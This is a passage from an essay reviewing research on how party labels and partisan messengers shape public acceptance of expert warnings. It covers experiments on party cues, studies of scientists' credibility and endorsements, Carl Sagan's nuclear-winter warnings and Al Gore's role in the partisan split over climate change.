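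Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, reports that neither candidate's endorsement raised support for a policy within his own party, but each lowered it in the other party. In a separate experiment, President George W. Bush's endorsement also failed to persuade Republicans and turned Democrats against the policy. Nicholson compared politicians with plain party labels as well, and concluded that the politicians, rather than the labels, polarised people. If warnings work in the same way, a senator who speaks about a danger could alienate the rival party's voters without persuading any of his own.

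Other researchers have not always found this imbalance. Coppock describes the usual pattern of the past two decades as support rising in the politician's own party and falling in the other. Bullock's review of earlier experiments includes one by Baum and Groeling (2009), in which 1,610 undergraduates responded more to their own party's praise or criticism of a president than to the rival party's. Nicholson's experiment took place in the middle of a campaign, which may help explain the difference. Many Republicans may already have taken McCain's position into account, so reading it again gave them no reason to change their views.

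Some of the apparent repulsion may also express dislike for a politician. Coppock reanalysed an experiment that asked people how much they liked various foods, after telling some of them that a dish was a favourite of Donald Trump or Barack Obama. People reported more dislike for foods that the rival party's president enjoyed. Coppock doubts that their tastes had changed. They may have rated the food lower to show disapproval of the president, since the survey gave them no other way to do so. Someone who reports that a senator's warning has left her less worried could also be expressing disapproval of the senator.

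### How detail weakens a party label

Cohen's students had little to judge the plan by, because only one or two of the 4 to 11 paragraphs in each article described it. To find out what people would do with more information, Bullock showed American adults a 16-paragraph article about changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He used 10 of the paragraphs to vary the policy.

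In one version, the changes expanded coverage for nearly 100,000 people in Wisconsin, abolished small charges for seeing a doctor and paid for an eye examination every year instead of every two years. Another version cut coverage by a similar amount. Some readers learned that 80 of 89 Democrats in the state House had voted for the bill and 62 of 69 Republicans had voted against it. Others read that the parties had voted the other way round, and others read nothing about either party.

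Bullock found that policy mattered more than party, the opposite of Cohen's finding. Switching the policy from expansion to cuts moved attitudes by 21 to 28 per cent of the scale, while reversing the parties' positions moved them by only 9 to 11 per cent. He also found no sign that the party labels made people pay less attention to the policy.

The table compares these results with two other experiments that Bullock reviewed. Arceneaux (2008) described a political candidate and asked how much people wanted him to win, and Berinsky (2009) asked about sending American troops to South Korea. All effects are percentages of the relevant scale.

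| Experiment | Participants | Information about the policy | Effect of changing the policy or facts | Effect of changing the party cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | 28 to 79 partisan students per study | 1–2 paragraphs | 15–21% | 25–43% |
| Arceneaux | 1,126 adults | 2–3 sentences | 4% or 28%, depending on the issue | 17% or 27%, depending on the issue |
| Berinsky | 4,019 adults | 1–3 sentences | 5–12% | 12–22% |
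| Bullock | 2,473 and 3,713 adults | 10 paragraphs | 21–28% | 9–11% |

The experiments differ in too many ways for the table to prove that the amount of detail explains their different results. Bullock's participants were not only better informed but also ordinary adults, and a change in Medicaid coverage differs in size from a new casualty estimate. Tappin and McKay addressed this by varying the amount of information within a single experiment. They also tested a competing idea, that people follow their party because they don't think hard enough.

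*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) reports two large experiments with American adults. Giving people information about a policy reduced the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. This agrees with Cohen's finding that students who followed party labels had read as carefully as students who saw no labels. Thinking harder is of limited use when people know only which party supports a bill.

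The result favours the shortcut explanation but isn't conclusive. *Policy over party* (2026), a summary by the NOMIS Foundation, reports the researchers' caution that some people may treat policy details as new clues to what suits their social group. A Democrat who learns that a bill cuts welfare payments may oppose it because they dislike the cuts, or because the cuts suggest it is a Republican sort of bill. The effect of information also varied by issue.

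Most people encounter party cues in the news rather than in experiments. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, took 70 real articles about political proposals and made two versions of each, one with references to the parties' positions and one without. He tested them on representative samples totalling 12,177 Americans. The cues had mostly modest effects on opinion. Skytte points out that real news usually contains more policy information than experimental texts, and that its party cues are subtler and more ambiguous.

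His method measures only what the party cues in a single article add to what readers already know about the parties. People who read an article on gun control with every mention of Democrats and Republicans deleted will still know where each party stands. Party could therefore have shaped their opinions for years, even if deleting those mentions makes little difference. On a subject where readers don't yet know the parties' positions, they might learn more from such mentions.

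### Arguments that contradict a party leader

A party leader may dismiss a warning. Identity-protective cognition suggests that the leader's supporters will then stop listening to the evidence. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested this with 48 messages on 24 policy issues in their 2023 paper, *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*.

The announcement *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) describes a September 2021 study of more than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden. On each issue, each participant saw their party leader's position, an argument against it, both, or neither. For instance, some Trump voters read that Trump approved of waterboarding terrorism suspects. Others read that, according to a Senate report, the CIA had concluded that such methods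 rarely produced reliable intelligence.

Invented numbers show what the comparison can reveal. Suppose that Trump voters' support for waterboarding averages 5.0 on a seven-point scale, that the argument alone lowers it to 4.6, and that Trump's position alone raises it to 5.6. If people treat the two as separate pieces of evidence, those who see both should average about 5.2, because the argument still takes off 0.4:

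5.0 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 5.2

If Trump's position makes them ignore the argument, they should stay at 5.6.

Tappin and colleagues found that arguments changed minds about as much whether or not people knew that their party's leader disagreed, across issues and demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reproduced these results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, and the results held up under several further checks.

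However, the leader's position often moved people more than the argument did. In the invented example, people who saw both ended up at 5.2, further from the argument's conclusion than people who had seen neither. A scientist's warning could persuade Republicans just as much after a Republican president had dismissed it, but they could still end up less worried than they were before either spoke.

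The experiment also doesn't show why people follow their leader. According to the announcement, leaders' positions influence people because they contain useful information, not because of blind loyalty. But the averages would look the same if people shifted towards their leader out of loyalty and then shifted back a little because of a good argument. The results count against the idea that loyalty blocks evidence, but they are less informative about whether loyalty is also a motive. Tappin and colleagues note that other arguments might have worked differently, and that the leaders' positions came without the supporting talking points that partisan media usually provide.

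Their experiment did not have a rival politician deliver the arguments, but *Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023) came closer. During the 2020 election, the researchers played recordings about immigration to more than 13,000 Republicans and Democrats. The recordings were based on speeches by Obama and Trump, with one favourable to immigrants and one hostile to them from each president. Some people heard the president himself, others heard an actor read the same words without learning which president had spoken them, and a comparison group heard nothing.

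The presidents moved the beliefs of members of both parties by about 2 to 8 per cent in the direction of the speech, and the effect was statistically significant in seven cases out of eight. In nearly all cases, most of the effect also appeared when the actor read the same words. A president's identity made a clear difference only when he told his own party something it did not expect from him. Speeches still persuaded people when the rival party's president gave them, which is hard to reconcile with Nicholson's finding that rivals push people away from the policies they support. However, these participants heard the politician make a whole argument, while Nicholson's read only that he supported a policy.

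### Issues the parties already fight over

An expert may need a party label to change the public's mind on some issues but not on others. Guisinger and Saunders argue in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* that experiments on party cues produce conflicting results partly because each usually covers a single issue. They ran nine similar experiments on international questions, including climate change, the rise of China, international institutions and the use of military force. In each experiment, people read a view that many experts hold, attributed to a Republican expert, a Democratic expert or an expert with no stated party.

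Guisinger and Saunders expected the effect of experts' messages to depend on how many people did not already share the experts' view, since those who agree have no room to move towards it, and on how far the parties had divided. When many people did not share the view and the parties were not far apart, every version of the message moved opinion towards the experts, even when the expert belonged to the rival party. When the parties had divided, people resisted experts without a party label, and messages with a label drove the two sides further apart.

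Researchers cannot randomly assign which issues are partisan, so some other difference between the nine questions may explain part of the pattern. The pattern still helps explain why the other studies reached such different results. The study by Afrouzi and colleagues does not fit it, because the speeches in that study brought the parties' beliefs closer together on immigration, one of the most divided subjects in American politics.

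Cohen's results can be reconciled with those of Guisinger and Saunders, even though no student had heard of his welfare plan and the party labels still had enormous effects. The plan was new, but the parties had argued about welfare for decades. Cohen also told students that nearly all of one party supported the plan and nearly all of the other opposed it, whereas Guisinger and Saunders attached a single party's name to an expert view. A Republican who hears that almost every Democrat in Congress accepts a warning and almost every Republican rejects it learns her own party's position. She would not learn that from hearing one Democratic expert give the warning.

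People who know little about a policy can learn a great deal from a description of it or from news of their party's position, but neither is likely to add much for people who have long held firm views. Cohen expected party labels to have less influence on views about abortion and capital punishment, where the moral stakes are already clear to most people, and none on the choice of kitchenware, where party is irrelevant. Labels should therefore have the most influence on subjects that seem political but about which people know few details.

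### Do conservatives follow their party more than liberals?

Some psychologists have suspected that conservatives are more inclined than liberals to follow their party, because the two groups differ on average in their style of thinking. Ditto and colleagues (2019) found in a meta-analysis that both groups were similarly receptive to party cues. Critics replied that the studies had not used a representative set of issues. If researchers happen to choose issues on which liberals are especially loyal, the results could hide a real difference.

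*American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues*, a preprint, reports four experiments designed to address this criticism, each with more than 1,200 participants. The first two used samples that matched the population on set characteristics and found convincing similarity between liberals and conservatives. The third used people who were easy to recruit and found that conservatives followed party cues significantly more than liberals. The fourth again used a representative sample and found similarity on most measures of ideology. The exception was right-wing authoritarianism, a measure of deference to established authority and hostility to people who break with convention.

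Liberals and conservatives showed the usual differences in thinking style in these experiments, but this did not reliably lead them to use party cues differently. The only clear difference in cue use came from the least representative sample, so the evidence for a general conservative tendency to follow the party is weak. Liberals and conservatives also behaved much alike in Cohen's research, and in the immigration experiment each president had extra influence over his own party in the same circumstances.

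These averages don't rule out a difference on a particular subject. Republicans and Democrats might be equally ready to follow their leaders in general but respond differently to a warning about the climate, because their leaders have told them different things and they would lose different things by accepting the warning.

### A danger without a party position

None of these experiments tested a warning of human extinction, and almost all measured support for a policy rather than belief in a risk. Any conclusion drawn from them about an unfamiliar danger, such as an engineered virus, is therefore an inference.

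If Guisinger and Saunders are right, a warning should persuade the most people if it comes before the parties have taken sides. At that stage, Republicans may learn even from an expert who is a Democrat. A well-known politician is a riskier messenger, because Nicholson's results suggest that the name alone may put off members of the other party. But they may still listen if the politician makes the case at length, as they did with Obama and Trump on immigration.

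The same lack of settled opinion could quickly make the subject partisan. Most people know very little about engineered viruses, and proposals to regulate laboratories already sound political. If nearly all politicians in one party publicly supported such a proposal and nearly all in the other opposed it, the public would be in much the same position as Cohen's students. The party labels would be among the few things people knew about the proposal.

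Detailed information might protect against this, but probably more when people judge remedies than when they judge the danger itself. A reader of Bullock's article could decide from her own values whether the state should pay for more eye examinations, and could judge in the same way whether a licensing law for laboratories seemed too costly or intrusive. But ten paragraphs on virology would not enable her to judge whether a virus could kill everyone.

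## What experts lose when they are seen as partisan

Before people can rely on an expert, they have to decide who counts as one. Experiments show that they consider credentials, such as a doctorate or a post at a good university, but also what the expert has concluded and what sort of person he appears to be.

### How people decide who is an expert

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman demonstrated this in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011) with about 1,500 American adults. They invented several scientists, each with a doctorate from one leading university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Participants imagined a friend was thinking of reading a book by one of these men and wanted to know whether he seemed a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. Some participants read an excerpt in which the scientist called climate change an established danger,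 while others read one in which the same man called the evidence unsettled. The researchers repeated the test with the burial of nuclear waste and laws on carrying concealed handguns.

One study grouped participants by cultural outlook instead of party. Hierarchical individualists, who respect traditional authority and dislike government interference, are mostly conservative in the United States. Egalitarian communitarians, who want more equality and collective responsibility, are mostly liberal. When a scientist called climate change an established danger, hierarchical individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to consider him an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, egalitarian communitarians were the less likely group, by over 50 points.

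Discounting some experts can also distort a person's idea of what scientists in general believe. Suppose someone comes across nine scientists who warn of a danger and one who doesn't, but accepts only a quarter of the nine as real experts. She will remember about two experts who warned of the danger for every one who didn't, and may honestly report that the experts are divided.

As with the faulty thermometer, participants may have honestly doubted a scientist whose conclusion seemed plainly wrong to them, and the experiment can't distinguish that reasoning from identity-protective cognition. Either way, credentials alone won't persuade people that a scientist is an expert if they strongly reject his conclusion.

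### Experts with recognisable values

An expert's apparent values can affect what people believe about a danger, as well as what they think of the expert. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, studied the argument over vaccinating American schoolgirls against human papillomavirus, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Health officials recommended the vaccine for girls of 11 or 12. Opponents of compulsory vaccination said the vaccine might have unknown side effects and would encourage girls to have sex.

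The 1,538 participants rated the vaccine's risks and benefits on several questions, which the researchers combined into a scale from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk). Of these participants, 254 answered without reading any arguments. Another 252 first read one argument for universal vaccination and one against, with no author named. The remaining 1,032 read the same two arguments with a photograph and a list of books above each.

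The photographs and books belonged to four fictional professors, all white men. One had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, and another *People Before Profit!* In earlier trials, people guessed the professors' opinions from these details, which the researchers adjusted until each man clearly represented a different outlook. The researchers then randomly assigned professors to arguments, which gave twelve possible pairings.

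The table shows the average ratings that the researchers' statistical model predicts for typical members of the two groups most likely to disagree. In an "expected" pairing, the egalitarian communitarian professor defends vaccination and the hierarchical individualist opposes it. In an "unexpected" pairing, they swap positions.

| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
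|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, no author | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Both arguments, expected professors | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Both arguments, professors equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Both arguments, unexpected professors | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

The groups disagreed more after reading balanced arguments, even when no author was named. The gap widened further when the expected professors made the arguments, and shrank to a size that chance could explain when the unexpected ones did. The unexpected pairing reassured opponents of the vaccine, but it also made the vaccine's natural supporters more worried, because they heard the case against vaccination from a man who shared their values. These two shifts are almost equal in the table because the model gives closeness to a speaker the same effect on everyone.

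Kahan and colleagues ran the groups without professors in April 2007 and the groups with professors in August, so only comparisons within each stage rest on random assignment. The professors' values and the readers' own outlooks together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in answers about the vaccine.

Kahan and colleagues advise campaigners against recruiting a conservative professor for a liberal cause to exploit these results, because people who suspect manipulation will take it as a sign that the case is weak. They cite Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, who ordered compulsory HPV vaccination in 2007. Observers thought that other conservatives might drop their opposition. Then it emerged that the vaccine's manufacturer had contributed to Perry's re-election campaign, and the legislature overturned the order. The researchers prefer debates in which people of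 varied values sincerely argue on both sides. In the experiment, the gap was 0.50 when the professors were equally close to the reader's values, compared with 0.83 in the expected pairing.

### Statements of scientific agreement

An individual expert's appearance and biography may reveal his values. A statement that nearly all scientists agree might avoid this problem because it isn't tied to any one person. But Kahan's account of expertise predicts that people will discount the scientists whose conclusions they dislike, and that such statements will therefore divide the public further.

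The evidence on climate change is mixed. Cook and Lewandowsky found some sign of a backlash in the United States, but van der Linden and colleagues found none. Kahan's critics add that the predicted polarisation mostly fails to appear when researchers directly test how the public reacts to statements of agreement on a range of subjects.

The political scientists Toby Bolsen and James Druckman examined what happens when someone accuses scientists of being political, which they call politicisation. A typical accusation is that politics influences most research and advocates pick the evidence they like, so nobody can be sure what the science shows. This implies, without identifying any error in the work, that the scientists would have agreed whatever the truth was, in which case a listener can learn nothing from their agreement.

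Slides from a 2018 Society for Risk Analysis webinar summarise their early experiments on new technologies. The charge weakened the effect of information that scientists agreed on. The researchers could counteract it by warning people in advance to expect such charges or by correcting the charge afterwards, and the warning worked better. Corrections worked best among people who had a reason to care about accuracy.

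Bolsen and Druckman then ran an experiment on climate change with a representative American sample (2018). Later reviews list it among the studies in which a statement of scientific agreement had no effect on conservatives or pushed them the other way. One would expect this contrast with the technologies if the parties' long quarrel over the climate had already had the same effect as the accusation. But the subjects differ in other ways too, and van der Linden's results also concerned climate change in the United States. The safest reading is that statements of agreement can persuade people across parties, but not reliably once they have heard for years that the scientists are partisan.

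### Asking for a policy

People may object to some kinds of public statements by experts more than others. A virologist who says that an engineered virus could kill millions is stating a risk. She is advocating a policy if she adds that Congress should license laboratories, and endorsing a candidate if she tells people to vote for the presidential candidate who would sign a licensing bill.

Kotcher and colleagues tested the first two acts in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). A team member describes the experiment in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* (The Conversation). In the summer of 2014, participants read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post promoting an interview he had given. In some versions he discussed new evidence or weighed the risks and benefits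 of several policies. In others he called for unspecified action on climate change, lower carbon emissions from coal-fired power plants, or more nuclear power plants.

Only the call for nuclear plants clearly damaged Wilson's credibility. His other requests did not noticeably reduce his credibility or that of the scientific community. Republicans generally like nuclear power more than Democrats do, so people probably did not find him less credible for sounding like a Democrat. The policy itself was contentious. Conservatives found Wilson less credible than other people did even when he advocated nothing, so he would not have won them over by staying silent about policy.

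Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports a sample of 1,235 Americans and quotes the researchers' conclusion that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate. That conclusion may be a little too strong. The post had at least five versions, so each group had fewer than 250 people, and the experiment could have missed a small loss of credibility. It was also a mild test, since participants saw only a post about an interview. Still, a review of research in *Advocacy defending science or destroying it* cites a later study by Cologna and colleagues (2022), which also found that climate scientists do not inherently lose public credibility by advocating.

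Wilson never mentioned a party, and participants considered all his statements more scientific than political. The article in The Conversation appeared shortly before the 2017 March for Science and cautioned that the findings might not apply to the march. Conservatives who saw it as a protest against President Trump might dismiss the scientists without considering what they said.

### Endorsing a candidate

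The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. Floyd Jiuyun Zhang's *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise during COVID-19* (2023) measured the consequences in an experiment with 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. According to Reason (2023), one group read a summary of the endorsement, while the comparison group read about the journal's new visual design. Both groups also read that *Nature* is one of the world's most prominent scientific publications.

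Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less. The endorsement revealed only the editors' political preference, but these supporters thought the journal less well informed about science as well as more biased. They also trusted scientists in general less, although only the editors of one journal had endorsed anyone. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly, but most of these increases were too small to distinguish from chance.

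Zhang also offered participants articles from *Nature* about how well Covid-19 vaccines worked. According to UnHerd, the endorsement reduced Trump supporters' requests for the journal's Covid information by 14.2 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than a rating of trust, because participants had to choose whether to read something. It does not show that they came to doubt the vaccines, but those who turned down the articles missed information that could have changed their minds.

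The endorsement had little apparent effect on what people thought of Biden or Trump. In a passage that The American Spectator quotes, Zhang concludes that the small gains among Biden's supporters did not make up for the losses among Trump's.

Few American voters read *Nature*, and many of those Zhang surveyed would not otherwise have heard of its endorsement. The endorsement therefore probably did much less damage among voters as a whole in 2020 than among participants who read the summary. But if some people in the comparison group already knew of the endorsement, Zhang would have underestimated its effect.

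A separate experiment, which its researchers describe in The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election*, also found that scientific journals' endorsements of Biden reduced trust in science, most among conservatives. People whose trust fell also said they were less likely to follow scientific advice on Covid-19, such as wearing a mask. This link is less certain than the fall in trust because the researchers controlled who read about the endorsements but not whose trust fell, and people who lose trust easily may differ in other ways from those who don't.

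### Scientists' political posts

In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) examined Twitter posts by 98,000 scientists from 2016 to 2022 and found a substantial amount of political expression. They then asked a representative sample of 3,700 Americans to judge profiles of fictional academics with different political leanings.

People found the politically neutral scientists most credible. Credibility fell steadily as the posts became more strongly political, and the loss was greatest among people with opposing views. Respondents also thought less of the scientists' research and were less willing to read it. Alabrese and colleagues report the same pattern in another version of the paper, with 4,000 respondents. They also showed the profiles to 135 journalists, who choose which experts the public hears from.

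These penalties seem to conflict with Kotcher's results, but Wilson's posts were about his own subject. A climate scientist who writes about coal plants is at least discussing something he has studied. If he attacks a party, he reveals a loyalty that might have shaped his research, and he tells his readers nothing about the climate. In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, he gives that party's supporters a reason to doubt that he shares their interests, and gives no one a new reason to think he is knowledgeable.

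These studies of advocacy, endorsements and posts measured how credible people found the scientist, how much they trusted science, or what they were willing to read or do. None establishes that people came to believe a scientific claim less. The HPV experiment did measure beliefs about a danger, and the gap between the two groups changed with the professors' values. But its professors signalled their outlook through several polemical books, and each faced an opponent who contradicted him. A scientist who has posted once about an election and whose warning is uncontested would probably lose less.

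### Carl Sagan and nuclear winter

The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom millions of Americans knew from his television series *Cosmos*, gave the most famous scientific warning of an existential risk in the 1980s. In October 1983 he told readers of *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, that a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the Earth.

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan published the technical paper in *Science* that December. They calculated that a war of several thousand megatons could put enough smoke and dust into the air to cut sunlight to a few per cent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. In a companion paper, Paul Ehrlich, Sagan and others wrote that they could not rule out human extinction.

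In the winter 1983–84 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan used these calculations to argue that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that might set off a nuclear winter. He put that level very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads, at a time when the two sides had tens of thousands. President Ronald Reagan was then building up American nuclear forces, and a large movement was campaigning to freeze them. The public heard about the science and the case for disarmament largely from the same man, within a few months of each other.

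Russell Seitz, writing in *The National Interest* in 1986, accused the nuclear winter scientists of promoting a political cause before their colleagues had properly examined the work. He also attacked their model, as did people who had no objection to Sagan's politics. The original calculation treated the Earth as a uniform surface without oceans, winds or seasons. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model that included them, and reported in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986 that the cooling would be much milder. They thought it extremely unlikely that the outcome would threaten humanity's survival, though they still expected serious harm to agriculture far from the fighting. Schneider spent much of his career warning the public about global warming, so a dislike of environmental warnings can hardly explain his objections.

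The scientific dispute over nuclear winter has continued since the Cold War ended and Sagan died. Alan Robock and colleagues, using newer climate models, concluded in 2007 that a war fought with the arsenals of that time could still produce a nuclear winter. Other researchers, including a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, have disputed how much soot the fires would lift high enough to stay in the atmosphere. Someone could take either side of this dispute about fires and smoke without ever having heard of Sagan.

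Republican leaders could also accept much of Sagan's warning about nuclear winter while rejecting his remedy. In a 1985 interview with *The New York Times*, Reagan said that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might wipe out the Earth as we know it. The same year, his Defense Department told Congress that nuclear winter was possible, but that the danger strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence. No experiment from the time shows whether ordinary Republicans made the same distinction, or whether they would have believed a less political astronomer more readily.

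A failed prediction did more measurable damage to Sagan's reputation. In January 1991 he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia. Iraqi forces set the wells on fire, but little of the smoke rose that high, and Asia escaped the disruption. Sagan later admitted the mistake in print. Garrard (2016), in *Beyond advocacy*, argues that the main threat to a scientist's credibility is poorly supported advocacy, rather than advocacy itself. The failed forecast gave sceptics of nuclear winter a stronger argument than complaints about Sagan's politics, because it concerned a related effect and everyone could check it.

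### The price of staying silent

In *Risks of Academics' Political Engagement on Social Media*, Alabrese accepts that experts protect trust by remaining apolitical, but notes that doing so can also keep scientific information out of public debate. Listeners who expect an expert to speak up about real dangers may also take her silence as a sign that there is nothing to fear.

*Nature*'s editors gave a version of this reply in a March 2023 editorial responding to Zhang's study. They maintained that the journal should endorse candidates when the occasion demands it, even if endorsements do not always change minds. They thought it wrong to stay quiet about a candidate who, in their view, threatened science. Zhang's experiment weakens the practical case for the endorsement he studied, since the journal lost trust and he found little sign that it changed anyone's view of the candidates, but it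 can't refute the editors' claim about duty.

Advocating a policy is more worthwhile, because it seems to damage experts' credibility less and may achieve something. Suppose that a public campaign by virologists would raise the chance of a laboratory safety law from 30 to 35 per cent, but would also make the law's opponents trust them less, and so reduce the chance of passing an equally valuable law a few years later. They should still campaign if that later chance fell by 2 percentage points, but not if it fell by 10. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Kotcher, Zhang and Alabrese all measured how much credibility experts lose with the public, but not whether advocacy changes the law.

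How much experts lose when they are seen as partisan also depends on whose votes their proposal needs. A party that controls Congress and the presidency can often fund research without the opposition's help, so experts the opposition distrusts may still get the money. But a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which one party almost never holds alone. Sagan wanted deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, and any treaty to make them permanent would have needed the votes of senators who supported Reagan's build-up.

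## Al Gore and the partisan split over climate change

Unlike Carl Sagan, who never ran for office, Al Gore had been a Democratic congressman, senator, vice president and presidential candidate before he became the best-known person warning about climate change. Republicans grew more sceptical of climate science while he was its most visible advocate, and people often blame him for the shift. Much else happened in American politics in those years, so the timing alone is weak evidence that he caused it.

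### From near agreement to a wide gap

Both parties once supported environmental laws. Guber (2017) recalls in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* that the Senate passed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 with no votes against them. When Congress strengthened the act in 1990, the Republican Mitch McConnell was one of 89 senators who voted in favour, and Jim Inhofe, another Republican, cosponsored the bill in the House. In 2015, Inhofe, by then a senator, threw a snowball on the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming.

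Gore published a book on the environment in 1992, the year he became Bill Clinton's running mate, and President George H. W. Bush mocked him as "Ozone Man" during the campaign. Ordinary voters still hardly differed by party over whether the world was warming. In a 1997 survey by Jon Krosnick and colleagues, 73 per cent of strong Democrats and 68 per cent of strong Republicans said it was.

That autumn the Clinton administration campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on richer countries' greenhouse gas emissions, and Gore flew to Japan in December to help conclude it. Krosnick and colleagues found that the views of strong Democrats and strong Republicans diverged during the debate. The Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and Clinton never asked it to approve the protocol.

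Gore lost the 2000 presidential election to George W. Bush after the Supreme Court ended a five-week dispute over Florida's votes. Bush had promised during the campaign to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, but in March 2001 he dropped the promise and rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

*An Inconvenient Truth*, a documentary built around Gore's slide lecture on the climate, opened in May 2006. It won an Academy Award in 2007, and Gore shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *Partisan Polarization Widens in the U.S.*, point out that the panel also published a major report in 2007, which called the evidence for warming "unequivocal" and human activity "very likely" the cause. The public heard the scientists' firmest statement yet and Gore's campaign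 at about the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects.

In 2008 both candidates for president, Barack Obama and John McCain, favoured a cap on emissions. The House passed a bill to create one in June 2009, by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour. The Senate abandoned the effort in July 2010 without a vote. By then the country had been through a severe recession, the Tea Party movement had begun to protest against taxes and government spending, and critics had claimed that leaked emails from the University of East Anglia showed climate scientists manipulating their results.

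Gallup's *Partisan Differences Growing on a Number of Issues* (2017) reported that 89 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans worried "a great deal" or "a fair amount" about global warming. The gap was 49 percentage points, up from 14 in 2000. In March 2018, Gallup's figures were 91 and 33 per cent. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because a poll of about 1,000 people includes only a few hundred from each party. *Democrats Drive Rise in Concern About Global Warming* (Norman, 2017) gives 90 and 36 per cent for 2017, with a margin of error of seven points for each party.

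More recent figures use a stricter measure, the share who worry "a great deal". Gallup's *Record-High 48% Call Global Warming a Serious Threat* (2025) put that share at 70 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans. A year later the Republican figure fell to 6 per cent, the lowest on record, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026). The parties also disagree about the cause of warming. Kennedy and Pula (2026) report Pew Research Center surveys on this question from 2016 to 2026 in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*.

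| Question | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry "a great deal" or "a fair amount" (Gallup) | 2000 | – | – | 14 |
| | 2017 | 89% | 40% | 49 |
| | 2018 | 91% | 33% | 58 |
| Worry "a great deal" (Gallup) | 2017 | 66% | 18% | 48 |
| | 2025 | 70% | 8% | 62 |
| Warming due more to human pollution than to natural changes (Gallup) | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |
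| Warming mostly due to human activity (Pew) | 2016 | 66% | 20% | 46 |
| | 2026 | 75% | 21% | 54 |

Pew's percentages are lower than Gallup's partly because Pew also lets people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they are not sure.

By 2017 the gap in worry between Democrats and Republicans had grown by 35 points, of which, by a rough estimate, about 25 came from Republicans worrying less and 10 from Democrats worrying more. The estimate starts from 2000, when 72 per cent of all Americans worried at least a fair amount. If the parties were about equal in size and independents stood midway between them, about 79 per cent of Democrats and 65 per cent of Republicans worried that much. Gallup likewise attributes the widening largely to growing Republican scepticism, and dates it from the mid-2000s.

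Democrats' views have changed more than Republicans' in recent years. The share of Democrats who worry "a great deal" about climate change averaged 49 per cent from 2009 to 2016 and 69 per cent afterwards, while the Republican average fell from 15 to 11 per cent. In Pew's surveys, Republican belief that humans are causing climate change has hardly changed since 2016. If Gore did drive Republicans away, he must have done so mainly before then.

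### What the Gore hypothesis claims

In a 2017 article in The Conversation, the political scientists Dominik Stecula and Eric Merkley wrote that Gore "likely played a role" in turning Republicans against the climate message, and that his film may have been a catalyst for the split. They observed that the public usually follows political leaders on new and complicated subjects, and that Americans increasingly dislike the other party. They suggested that Republicans who knew little about the climate heard about it from a Democrat they disliked, and took his support for climate science as a reason to doubt it.

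The hypothesis is that Republicans became more sceptical of climate science than they would have been if Gore had not become its leading advocate. This would be a backlash, so the hypothesis is false if Republicans simply ignored him. It could be true even if Gore was not one of the largest causes of the split.

Gore's effect on Republicans also depends on what he is compared with. If he had stayed silent, they would have heard less about climate change overall. If a scientist with no party affiliation had made an equally successful film, they would have heard the same warning from someone they had less reason to distrust. Gore's warning could therefore have been more effective than silence but less effective than the scientist's film.

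Stecula and Merkley counted how often Gore appeared in news stories about climate change, to show that Republicans heard about the subject through him.

| Share of climate stories that featured Gore | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 48% | 57% |
| Network television | 16% | 23% |
| High-circulation newspapers | 13% | 17% |

Inhofe, by then a leading Republican opponent of climate science in the Senate, appeared in none of Fox's climate stories in 2006 and in 1 per cent in 2007. *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, the two researchers' longer Breakthrough Institute essay, adds that 75 per cent of Republicans viewed Gore unfavourably when the film came out.

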